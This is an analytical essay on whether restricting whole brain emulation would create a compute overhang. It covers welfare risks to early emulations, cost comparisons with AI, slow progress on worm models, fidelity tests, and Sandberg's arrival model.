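Under this strategy, people may create an advanced digital system only if a chain of such replacements could connect it to a normally functioning human. Conventional AI would almost certainly fail this test, and emulations are the most likely to pass. Bradley and Saad saw this as a moral reason to pursue emulation ahead of machine learning.

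That apparent argument against delay applies only to emulations that work as a healthy brain does. The faulty ones that come first would fail the test. Researchers would also have to show that an emulation qualified before they ran it, by testing components and calculating how they would behave together, since building the whole thing to find out would break the rule. The strategy therefore forbids the trial and error that would normally produce a finished emulation, though it permits the finished emulation itself.

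Their 2025 paper is more pessimistic. It lists ten ways in which the company in their story might wrong Emma, the composite emulation, while making her safe to sell. For example, the company destroys unwanted copies and causes her pain to discourage certain thoughts. It also tricks her into believing that she has escaped and puts her through bereavement to see whether it changes her goals. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay such systems unless and until they have resolved the ethical problems.

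This proposal covers emulations by name and sets no date, but it would still allow scanning. In the story, the company begins to wrong Emma when it tries to run her, not while it is collecting scans. Bradley and Saad's argument doesn't require certainty that she is conscious. They think it is reasonable to put the probability at 50% or more and unreasonable to put it below 1%, and that even a 1% chance would leave the company with a great deal to justify. But they admit that avoiding the creation of such systems may be unrealistic.

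### Why the first emulations might fare worst

Because Emma is a composite of many brains, her processing is at first so disordered that she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state something like dreaming or psychosis, and after roughly another million she can think coherently. For much of that time her brain is in states that never occur in a healthy human brain, so even with advanced neuroscience, it might be impossible to tell whether she is suffering.

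Very bad models may be harmless. If the connections are much too weak, the network falls silent, which would resemble a coma in a living brain. If they are much too strong, it may fire all at once, as in a seizure. A network in either state may not be conscious, in which case it can't suffer. Nearly correct models are more worrying because they might be coherent enough to have experiences but faulty enough for those experiences to be terrible. A laboratory that improves its models gradually is likely to produce some like this before it produces a good one.

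Metzinger's account of suffering gives a reason to expect distress in a faulty emulation. He thinks a suffering creature can't escape a representation of its own loss of control and coherence. A faulty emulation might try to move an arm and find that nothing happens, or find its thoughts breaking off for no apparent reason. Gizmodo's article makes a similar point, that early systems would feel their own deficits.

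A missing body could also cause suffering. An adult brain expects a heartbeat, breathing and the touch of clothes, and an emulation without a simulated body would receive none of them. People who lose a limb often feel pain in the missing limb. Metzinger thinks that the feeling of owning an experience comes from locating oneself in a body. This suggests that a network that never had a body might be unable to suffer, but an emulation copied from an adult would inherit the adult's model of a body.

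The people running an emulation might not notice that it was suffering. It couldn't complain if nobody had connected its motor neurons to a voice or a screen. Similarly, surgical patients sometimes wake while a paralysing drug keeps them from moving, and they can look asleep to the staff. Researchers would have a complete record of the emulation's activity, but they would need to know which patterns indicated pain. A company might also prefer not to look, because, as Bradley and Saad observe, its incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself.

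### What a delay can undo

Together these arguments offer a reply to the overhang argument even if delay does build up an overhang. Stored scans don't suffer, however many there are and however long they are kept. If the caution proves unnecessary, people can lift the restriction and start running emulations. But if an emulation suffers when it is run, deleting it or its memories doesn't undo that suffering.

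The makers of an emulation can't easily compensate for harming it. Bradley and Saad argue that giving an emulation pleasure later wouldn't cancel the wrongs done to it. Benefits to other copies would do even less, just as a thief can't repair a theft by giving a present to a stranger. This is a problem for the overhang argument, because acting on it would expose a few early emulations to a serious risk of suffering so that later ones will have a better start. People normally require a very strong justification for harming some individuals in the hope of helping others.

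Bradley and Saad also respond to companies that say they must hurry before a less scrupulous rival gets there first. They call this reasoning perversely self-fulfilling, because companies that all accept it create the race they fear, which they could weaken by all rejecting it. That response doesn't work against the overhang argument. Spare computing capacity would build up even if every emulation laboratory agreed to wait, because chip makers will go on improving computers for other customers. Bradley and Saad's point about harming some to help others still applies, but with less force than usual, because both the victims and the beneficiaries would be emulations.

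Delay also gives people time to develop tests for suffering and to pass laws, which may be easier before there is an emulation industry. Bradley and Saad think people can judge the treatment of emulations more fairly now, while useful ones are a long way off and nobody has an incentive to discount their interests. Once employers depend on thousands of emulated workers, every proposal for rest periods or a right to refuse work will have opponents with money to lose. An early start may not lead to good laws even while emulations are few, because a few very profitable ones could be enough to create a lobby against protecting them.

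But waiting is reversible only in that the scan can still be run later. A government that lifts its restriction after twenty years can't recover those years, when emulations would have been scarce and expensive. If irreversible harm deserves special weight, the sudden release of a million badly treated copies should count for more than one emulation suffering for an afternoon. People who favour waiting can answer that nobody should lift the restriction until the tests and laws exist. That depends on the restriction staying in force until then, and on somebody producing the tests and laws.

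### Who would do the work

A delay won't produce a test for suffering unless someone does the research. If a country bans human runs until 2050 and funds no research on emulation welfare, the scientists who start the first run will know no more about its pain than scientists do today. They will also be able to start many more copies, so the delay will have built up an overhang without the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

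Metzinger accepts this, which is why he makes research funding half of his proposal. He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and he reports that it deliberately removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw them as a threat to their marketing. He concluded that scientists would have to find a workable solution themselves before political institutions could help.

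Metzinger concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might lead to the first case of it, and that malicious people could use a good theory of suffering to cause more. *We probably shouldn't solve consciousness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that solving consciousness may be necessary for emulation and digital sentience, so a solution could enable what the ban is supposed to prevent. This danger is smaller for emulation than for other conscious machines if, as Sandberg and Koene think, people can copy a brain without understanding it.

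Some of the work on protecting welfare can be done without emulations. Neuroscientists can look for patterns of brain activity that indicate pain in people, who can say what they feel, and then check for those patterns in living animals. Lawyers can draft rules on who may stop a run and who speaks for an emulation that can't speak for itself. Other questions can only be answered by running emulations. To find out whether a virtual painkiller works, researchers have to give it to an emulated animal and compare its effect with the effect of the real drug in a living one. Studying healthy brains also won't show what a half-correct model feels like.

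Metzinger's moratorium would probably forbid tests on emulated mice until 2050. Sandberg's rule would allow them if the emulations received the care that a laboratory owes a living mouse. Anyone who wants researchers to learn from the delay therefore has a reason to prefer a ban that covers only human emulations. But the mouse tests would also perfect the neuron models, which would remove one of the last obstacles to running a stored human scan.

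## The case that emulations will come too late and cost too much for an overhang to matter

Spare computers and stored scans do no harm unless somebody wants to use them. The arguments so far, both for and against delay, depend on many people wanting to, mainly because copied workers would be cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt this. It predicts that AI will probably match human ability before anyone can emulate a human brain, and will then do the same work for far less money.

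The writer, whom the news aggregator PulseAugur lists as djbinder, thinks emulations probably couldn't make the arrival of AGI safer. He leaves aside whether emulations have moral status and doesn't discuss restricting emulation for their sake, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to the overhang. He says the ideas are his own, but he used the AI model Claude extensively for the text and the estimates. Claude also wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so the main figures are worth checking against other work.

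### Months of chemistry

djbinder expects human emulation to be decades away without AGI. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, but he says he could easily be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests a few decades. These forecasts aren't independent, because djbinder relies on Schons, and an Allen Institute scientist helped write the 2025 report that Schons led.

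Schons has a generic brain in mind, which djbinder thinks probably couldn't learn. A lasting copy of a particular person would take even longer, and djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten.

AGI would speed up the design of experiments and the tracing of neurons through images, but it couldn't speed up the laboratory work much. To find out how neurons change over time, researchers would have to grow them in dishes, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. The memo allows three to twelve months for this stage, two to four for scanning and testing a mouse, and another two to four for scanning a human brain. Each stage depends on the one before. The whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time, but djbinder thinks it could easily take more than a year.

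More money wouldn't remove the wait for a human brain scan. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope. Technicians or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Every block would need four to five days of processing, mostly waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. djbinder estimates that 16,000 microscopes could image a brain in a year, and 64,000 could do it in three months. But extra microscopes wouldn't speed up the chemistry, which he thinks would always take at least several weeks. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of so many steps.

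Late arrival alone doesn't refute the overhang argument, since computers keep improving during the wait. Whether AGI comes first matters more, because if it does, machines will already be doing the jobs employers might have given to emulations.

### An hour of thought for $40,000

The memo's central estimate is that one human emulation needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents of computing. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers.

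Memory accounts for most of that number. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer must keep the state of each one in fast memory. In djbinder's central case this takes about two petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need 25,000 chips, which he rounds to 20,000. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, it costs $40,000 an hour.

The estimate already assumes efficient software. The program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it, instead of 10,000 times a second. Otherwise, an emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips. The program would also leave out the weakest synapses, although nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly without them. Keeping them all would double the cost to $80,000 an hour.

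An emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. The neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds per step. The chips would have 20 microseconds for each step at five times human speed, but only 10 at ten times.

An hour of emulated thought would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on the speed. A skilled office worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

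Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, with one to three petabytes of memory. But he assumes the simplest possible neurons, while djbinder's are more detailed and can learn, so the match is partly a coincidence. The two estimates also aren't independent, since djbinder took his figures for neurons and synapses from the 2025 report. A reader commenting on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, started with the computing needed for the AI model GPT-4 and multiplied it by a series of guesses about how much more complicated a brain is. His estimate was far higher, at 1.2 million A100s, an older Nvidia chip, costing $30 billion for one emulation. The true cost could be many times higher or lower than djbinder's estimate, but a first emulation on today's hardware would almost certainly cost more than a human worker.

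AI is much cheaper to run than an emulation would be. According to djbinder, the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. He admits these comparisons are imperfect, but the gap is so wide that even a large error wouldn't close it.

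Shulman's prediction that owners would keep adding copies depends on each copy earning more than the computer it runs on costs. If AI does the same work for less, no employer will pay an emulation enough to cover its computing. The computers would also already be running AI, leaving much less spare capacity than in the overhang argument. When a ban ended, a company would have to switch off more than a thousand AI workers to make room for one emulation.

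### Between seven and eight halvings

Those prices are for 2026 hardware. For an emulation at real speed to cost the same as a $200 worker, the price would have to fall 200-fold from $40,000, which takes between seven and eight halvings. At five times real speed, the price would have to fall only 40-fold, which takes between five and six.

| Time for the price to halve | Years to match the worker at real speed | Years to match the worker at five times real speed |
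|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 15 | 11 |
| 3 years | 23 | 16 |
| 4 years | 31 | 21 |

The memo gives no price trend. For graphics chips, the price of a given amount of processing has tended to halve every two to three years. If that continued, an emulation running at real speed would cost the same as the worker around 2041 to 2049. But djbinder's number of chips depends on memory rather than processing. An emulation would still need 20,000 chips if each new chip calculated twice as fast but held no more data. If the price of fast memory falls more slowly than the price of processing, the wait will be longer.

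Emulations are also less likely to be expensive if they come late. Suppose AGI never arrives and the first human emulation runs in 2048, in line with Schons's guess. If prices have halved every two years since 2026, it will cost about $20 an hour, and if they have halved every three years, about $250. Emulations could then compete with human workers almost from the start. They are likely to start out expensive only if AGI comes soon and makes emulation possible while hardware is still much like today's.

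Even then, a long restriction could last until emulations were cheap. If AGI made emulation possible in 2034 and prices halved every two years, an hour would cost $2,500 that year, so there would probably be only a few emulations without a ban. If governments banned running emulations for twenty years, an hour would cost about $2.40 when the ban ended, or about $60 if prices halved every three years instead.

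But cheaper chips wouldn't help emulations compete with AI, because AI runs on the same chips and would get cheaper too. Emulations could catch up only through better software, and simplifying the synapses further may not gain much. Even if simulating the synapses took no computing, simulating the neurons in djbinder's model would still take about 2,300 chips.

A more drastic method is distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate the emulation. An estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, which djbinder cites, implies that a computer could match the brain's mental work with about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation takes, so an hour of thought would cost about $40 on today's hardware. However, djbinder expects distillation to work well only for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, and doubts that it could capture how their beliefs change over months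 or years. He also warns that creating the training data might mean running an emulated person through years of experience. Purpose-built AI would probably still be cheaper, because it needn't copy the parts of a brain that don't help with the job.

### Running emulations at a loss

At a workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023, Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai named two main motives for emulation, the wish to live on after death and the value of emulated workers. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more in total than AGI. That condition matters much less to a dying person who wants to live on than to an employer who wants workers.

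At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. Hardly anyone could afford that, but an emulation can be paused. Running it for an hour a week would cost about $2 million a year, which some rich people might pay to avoid disappearing. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion said he would probably volunteer for uploading if he had only a few weeks to live.

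People who want to survive as emulations will want their own scans run, usually once each, so this demand depends on the number of stored scans as much as on spare computers. During a twenty-year ban, many people could die and leave money for their emulations to be run later. Those emulations might all start within months of the ban ending, but they would be of thousands of different people rather than a million copies of one good employee.

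Schons hopes that scientists could try some experiments on emulations before living subjects, for example in mental health research, and use emulations to study how brain activity relates to consciousness. AI can't replace an emulation when the emulated brain itself is what researchers are studying. A trial that ran 1,000 copies for an hour each, some of them perhaps severely depressed throughout, would cost $40 million at today's prices and $200,000 once prices had fallen 200-fold.

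Some bereaved families would pay to talk to an emulation of the person they had lost. Many would probably settle for a far cheaper chatbot trained on the person's messages.

People who want to mistreat emulations don't need to make a profit from it either. The workshop report lists the mistreatment of conscious emulations among its main ethical concerns, along with failed uploads and poor security. A police state would need only one copy of a dissident to interrogate, and could easily afford $40,000 an hour to run it. A private sadist would have to wait for lower prices or steal the processing time.

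Competition from AI would therefore remove most of the economic danger of an overhang, but not the welfare problem. AI can do an emulation's work, but it can't replace an emulation made to give a dying person more life or a torturer a particular victim. There would be fewer emulations, and a larger share would exist because of what they could feel.

### Hopes of getting there before AGI

The workshop's thirty researchers met to consider whether emulation could arrive before AGI. An emulation might share human values because it is a copy of a human brain, and it could then help people control other AI. Foresight Institute says this strategy can work only if AGI doesn't come very soon, a concerted effort can speed emulation up a great deal, and rushing doesn't create other risks or ethical problems.

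Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome, one of several very optimistic speakers, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought that scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Three of those five years have passed, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget of $100 billion for a human wiring diagram, a thousand times McIntyre's figure for the scan.

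David Dalrymple, then at Oxford University, presented the most detailed plan, which he thought might produce human uploads before 2040 given unlimited funding. According to the LessWrong discussion of his talk, the purpose is to make AI safe by copying safety researchers and running them faster, whereas people usually hope to do so by slowing down AI or making the researchers more productive.

He worked out during the discussion that the microscopes for the scan would cost $120 billion. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which becomes 1.9 cubic metres if a gel swells the tissue elevenfold in each direction. One microscope can image about a hundred-trillionth of a cubic metre per second, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each.

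X-rays from particle accelerators could do the imaging for about $3 billion, but they would reveal far less about which proteins sit on each neuron. Dalrymple put the chance that those proteins would be an obstacle at about 70%. X-rays would be enough only if researchers could work out the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses.

The memo's scan would need nearly 400 times less microscope time than Dalrymple's. It would use a faster kind of microscope that doesn't yet have the necessary resolution. If that kind of microscope can't reach that resolution, emulation could come much later than a year after AGI.

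In a later comment, Dalrymple said he was no longer pursuing uploading. He thought uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even if that problem were solved, he didn't think uploading would save the world. Another commenter pointed out that an emulated physicist who couldn't build on new knowledge wouldn't write groundbreaking papers. Such an emulation would also be a poor safety researcher, and few employers would want thousands of copies of it.

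The main concern in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is that trying to reach emulation first might also bring AGI closer. But the memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The concern and the estimate could both be right, because $100 million is tiny compared with the programme Dalrymple had in mind.

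### If governments halt AI

In djbinder's view, the most favourable case for emulation is a worldwide halt to further AI development. If the halt began before AI could do everything people can, employers might still want emulated workers for the remaining jobs. To compete, emulations would then have to cost less than $200 an hour, rather than less than a few cents.

Emulations could help with AI safety only if they were ready before the halt collapsed. If the chance of collapse is the same every month and the average halt lasts L months, the chance that a halt lasts at least T months is e^(−T/L). The memo assumes that an emulation takes 12 months to build. A halt that lasts one year on average has a 37% chance of surviving that long, and one that lasts ten years on average has a 90% chance. On the same assumptions, spending $100 million beforehand would bring emulation forward by about nine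 days and raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

Building an emulation in 12 months would require AGI-level AI to help with the research. If governments stopped AI before it reached that level, emulation would still be decades away, so the halt would have to last decades too.

The memo puts the chance that emulations are useful for safety at 10%, and the chance that the political situation then allows a halt at 10%, or 1% for both, though these are guesses. For the overhang argument, the chance of a halt matters more than the combined 1%, because companies could make money from emulations whether or not emulations made AI safer.

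A halt could also leave many chips idle. Companies use large numbers of them to train new AI models and would look for other uses if that training became illegal. Unless governments limited chip production too, the number of idle chips could grow for as long as the halt lasted. If governments had also banned emulation runs, any company that wanted more digital workers than existing AI could provide would have a strong reason to lobby against that ban.

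## Whether emulations would be ready when a restriction ends

A laboratory can't start an emulation without neuron models good enough to make a human scan behave like the brain it came from, even if it has the scan, idle chips, a licence and companies that want digital workers. The overhang argument depends on permission being the only thing missing when a restriction ends, which will be true only if people can finish the neuron models while the restriction is in force.

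### Fitting a model to a brain

The equations in a neuron model have adjustable numbers, such as how fast a cell recovers after firing or how strongly a synapse pushes the next cell. Researchers set these numbers in a loop. They record the activity of a living animal and adjust the model until it reproduces part of the recording. Then they run the model and compare it with a part they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its movements with the animal's. If the two differ, they look for a wrong number or a missing process, measure it in the animal, and try again. Zanichelli and colleagues think only this loop can settle which biological details an emulation needs.

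Modellers used to adjust the numbers in a neuron model by hand. Some programs now generate many versions of a neuron, keep those whose spikes most resemble the real cell's, and vary those again. Others calculate which way to change each number to reduce the error, much as AI companies train their models. All these methods run the model over and over. That hardly matters for a single neuron, but fitting a whole human brain this way could mean starting thousands of slightly different versions of someone and discarding nearly all of them.

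Recordings alone often can't settle the numbers. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B, and

response = a × (activity of A) + b × (activity of B).

If neurons A and B always fire together, the recording reveals only the sum of a and b. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 fits as well as one with 0.5 for each, and their predictions differ only when one neuron fires without the other. To find the right pair, an experimenter has to activate one neuron without the other. Optogenetics makes this possible by giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even after long recordings under many conditions, many sets of numbers fit the data equally well.

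Under a restriction that covered animal models, researchers could go on recording and scanning brains, but they couldn't run models to find out which measurements were missing. They might spend twenty years scanning mouse brains without staining a protein that turns out to be essential, and they couldn't go back and stain it because scanning would have destroyed the brains. When the restriction ended, laboratories would have plenty of computers and data, but they would still have to find and correct their models' errors before an emulation worked.

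### Forty years of trying to run a worm

Nobody has ever banned emulations of the worm *C. elegans*. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed images because their computer, with only 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't do the job. Running an emulation should have been easy by comparison, since a single chip of the time could handle the worm's roughly 300 neurons.

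The map combined data from several animals and wasn't quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) reports that it left a major gap in the connections of the ventral cord, the main nerve along the worm's belly. Later maps filled the gap, but no faithful emulation followed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says that project leaders had expected to simulate the worm by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest, but that simulated worms still couldn't crawl or eat.

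The complaint about crawling was soon out of date, because BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, crawls in a zigzag towards a simulated attractant, and its neurons respond to what its body senses on the way. However, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that it includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and covers only this kind of behaviour. Its makers checked five of the model's neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the others by grouping similar cells. They then chose synapse properties that made the network's activity match recordings. The model shows that a worm-like network can produce worm-like crawling, but it isn't a copy of any worm.

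Progress has been so slow partly because worms are hard to record. Zanichelli and colleagues describe 16-minute recordings from about 60 crawling worms, which covered about 150 neurons in the head at 1.7 readings a second. Schons puts coverage lower, saying the best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one free to move. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current tracking software can follow.

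Each recording misses so many neurons that it is hard to fit a model of them all. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) instead uses a simplified statistical model to predict a worm's movements from the neurons that were recorded. That may be enough to study how worms crawl, but the model leaves out most of what an emulation has to reproduce.

More recordings would help. Simeon and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds at best. If errors kept falling at the same rate as data were added, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

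The wiring also leaves out some of the worm's signals. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use to signal each other, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes, so the integrate-and-fire equation used for flies doesn't describe them well.

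Up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms with the same genes. If a laboratory takes the wiring from one worm and the activity from another, it may be fitting its model's parameters to a combination that no real worm had.

Schons thinks critics of emulation make too much of the failure to emulate the worm. In some ways the worm is harder to record than animals with far more neurons, and larval zebrafish, which are transparent, are a better place to start. The tools are also newer than the worm's wiring diagram. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005 and could record large parts of the nervous system only later. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of zebrafish and fruit flies, and Schons gives the same range. Forty years of failure with the worm therefore doesn't mean that every animal will take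 that long.

But the worm case does show that people can have a finished scan and spare computing power for decades without producing an emulation. A home computer that can run the 2024 fly model could run more than 400 worm models with equally simple neurons, but nobody can make a faithful emulation of even one worm.

That is a reason to doubt that emulations would appear as soon as the law allows them, though the spare capacity would start to matter once somebody published good worm models.

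### Synapses that never change

Learning is probably the hardest part to get right. When someone learns a name, some of the synapses in their brain change strength, and over the following days neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Most large brain models leave out all of these changes, so their synapses keep their starting strengths however long the model runs.

A frozen emulation might still behave convincingly for a short time. It could answer a question about its childhood if the scan had captured the memory, and it might remember a telephone number for as long as the right neurons kept firing. Once that activity stopped, it would have no record of the conversation. It might greet the same researcher as a stranger every few minutes and still be able to feel pain.

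Modellers have good equations for the fastest changes in synapses. A synapse that fires repeatedly can run short of the chemical it releases and then recover within seconds, and fairly simple models fit this well. For longer-lasting changes, modellers often use a timing rule in which a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The basic rule fails to predict what happens when neurons fire quickly or in bursts. More elaborate versions do better, but changes that take hours or days involve long chains of chemical reactions that are very hard to follow in living tissue.

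Scanning doesn't solve this, because it records a brain at one moment and destroys it. Researchers therefore can't scan the same mouse's brain both before and after it learns a maze. Recordings that last for minutes end before the slow changes have had much effect.

Small errors in the rules could also build up. If a model strengthens a synapse by an extra 0.1% every hour, nobody will notice in a 16-minute test. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the synapse will be 2.7 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have ways of keeping their synapses in balance, and a good model would copy them, but researchers would have to run it for weeks to check that this had worked. So a restriction that allowed only short runs, perhaps to protect the emulations' welfare, would let researchers improve almost everything except learning.

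### How to tell whether a human emulation works

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes measuring it with many tests of neural activity, thought and behaviour.

The activity tests measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes vary, which cells fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Researchers already have a test of this kind for larval zebrafish, in which a model takes 10 seconds of recorded activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. An animal's brain never does exactly the same thing twice, so it would be unreasonable to require a perfect score. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 accepting errors smaller than this natural variation.

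Linssen and Koene would check an emulation's behaviour with many of the tests that psychologists give to living people. The emulation might have to find its way through a maze, remember which letter appeared three steps back in a sequence, or name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. It would also answer questions about private memories and its own state of mind. Its results should match the original person's rather than be good, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

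Neither behavioral tests nor tests of neural activity are enough on their own. Tuthill's model fly walked realistically even though it had a worm's wiring, and nobody can yet read a person's memories from a list of spikes.

Much of the activity testing doesn't require a complete brain. A laboratory could simulate a few thousand neurons of human cortex for a second and compare their firing with living tissue. Such a small simulation seems unlikely to be conscious. But tests such as describing its wedding or keeping track of a sequence of letters require an emulation that is awake and coherent, with working senses and some way to answer. An emulation that passed would have done most of the things that lead us to think other people are conscious. A ban on running human emulations would therefore also prevent researchers from gathering the most important evidence that one works.

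Some purely technical checks raise the same problem. If the computer updates the simulated neurons too rarely, they start firing in artificial unison. Linssen and Koene suggest checking such settings by running different versions of a model and comparing the results. If the model is a whole human brain, each version is another run of a person, and some versions will be faulty.

There is no agreed set of tests or passing score for emulations. Researchers could work on both during a restriction, and some of the work would have to happen then, because each test compares an emulation with a particular person, who has to be tested while alive. Linssen and Koene also see a case for testing the emulation immediately after the upload, before life without a biological body changes its personality. If a company stored 10,000 brains without testing their owners first, it could run the scans later, but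 it would have trouble showing that any of the emulations were accurate.

### Building the models without human runs

Some of the research that emulation needs could continue during a restriction, because neuroscientists can study how human synapses work without running a human emulation. They can keep a slice of brain tissue alive for hours, stimulate one cell and measure the response in another. Holler and colleagues did this with mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. With enough results like this, a modeller could estimate the strength of each synapse from a scan instead of giving every synapse the same weight, as the fly models do.

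Unlike slices, small animals have a complete nervous system that controls a body. A group led by Haspel has proposed systematically activating the worm's neurons to work out how each one responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues want to combine such experiments with detailed scans of the same animals to learn how structure determines function, then apply the results to mammalian brains.

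Even without a restriction, human emulations would have to depend heavily on rules learned from other animals and from tissue. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect that to change for the foreseeable future. According to the Allen Institute, even with far more computing power, scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. A ban on running human emulations would therefore mainly prevent people from checking the neuron models, and would delay their development less than one might expect.

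Progress could be slow for decades and then produce many emulations at once. A person's memories are mostly in the wiring, but the rules of learning are common to human neurons in general. Once somebody works out good rules, those rules should apply to every stored scan that records enough detail, so a company with 10,000 such scans wouldn't have to work them out separately for each one.

Nobody knows whether rules learned from animals will carry over to humans. The worm's smoothly varying signals make it a poor guide to human neurons, and a slice of cortex can't show how sleep or hormones affect a whole brain. Schons calls the plan to infer activity from structure speculative, but also thinks researchers have neglected it. Small omissions might matter a great deal. Linssen and Koene mention a common variant of one gene that affects working memory by changing how fast the brain breaks down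 dopamine, which a wiring diagram wouldn't show. They also warn that a scan that misses synapses could give the emulation amnesia.

Models developed this way might be nearly right when a ban ended, and the first human runs would reveal what was still wrong. Fixing it could take a month if a few parameters were badly set, or many years if the models needed data on a protein that nobody had recorded in any of the stored brains.

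### Stalled research or a true backlog

Suppose that in 2030 the neuron models need fifteen more years of work, and that governments restrict emulation from 2030 to 2050. If they forbid only running human emulations, and research on animals and tissue turns out to be enough to finish the models, the models will be ready in 2045. For the next five years only permission will be missing, and scans and computers will accumulate into a true backlog. As soon as the ban ends, laboratories can run as many emulations as they have computers for.

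If governments also forbid animal runs, and the remaining work can't be done without them, the fifteen years of work start when the ban ends in 2050. The first human emulation then runs in 2065, so there are no emulations ready to be copied in large numbers when the ban ends.

The broader ban also carries a risk, because computers keep improving while the research is stalled. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, about six times as many emulations could start at once after the five-year delay as with no delay, and about 1,000 times as many after the twenty-year delay. The broader ban avoids a sudden start in 2050 but creates a much larger compute overhang in 2065. But between 2050 and 2065, people would see fly and mouse emulations improve, and would have time to write new rules before the first human emulation is run.

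Which of these happens depends on what the restriction covers. A ban on every model built from a connectome would stall research most reliably. A ban that began with mice would let researchers finish flies and zebrafish, but they would learn whether their methods worked on mammals only after it ended. A ban on human runs alone is the most likely to build up a backlog, especially if it lasts long enough for people to perfect emulated mice and monkeys. A rule that forbade only copying would let researchers test human emulations from the start, so the neuron models would be ready whenever it was repealed.

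Whether emulations would be ready could also depend on how the law defines them. If a ban used Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum criteria, which require connections that grow and disappear, laboratories could legally keep improving frozen models of flies, mice and even people. They would have to stop before adding full learning to a model that met all the other criteria. When the ban ended, they might have excellent frozen models ready to copy in large numbers, but not yet have tested the rules of learning in a whole brain.

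Stalling the research also requires nearly every country to restrict it. If one country keeps running emulated mice and publishes its neuron models, laboratories elsewhere can download them. A country that banned all runs, expecting the work to stop, would then have a backlog without having done any of the research.

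## How many copies could run at once

If laboratories finish the neuron models while running human emulations is still illegal, the number of emulations that start when the ban ends will depend on how much computing power exists, how much of it people use for emulations, and how many brains have been scanned. Sandberg estimated part of this in his 2014 Monte Carlo model. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random thousands of times and counts how often each result comes up.

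### Whichever comes last

Sandberg's model gives computing, scanning and neuroscience a date each. He built each scenario in five steps.

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation has to reproduce, usually somewhere near the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and work out how much computing power that takes.
2. Draw a budget for the computer, between a million and a billion dollars, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
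3. Draw a future for computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar. Hardware arrives in the year when the budget first buys enough.
4. Draw a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins, and add about ten years, give or take ten, for it to succeed.
5. Add a time for the neuroscience to the same starting year, with a much wider spread (a standard deviation of thirty years).

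Then

arrival = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

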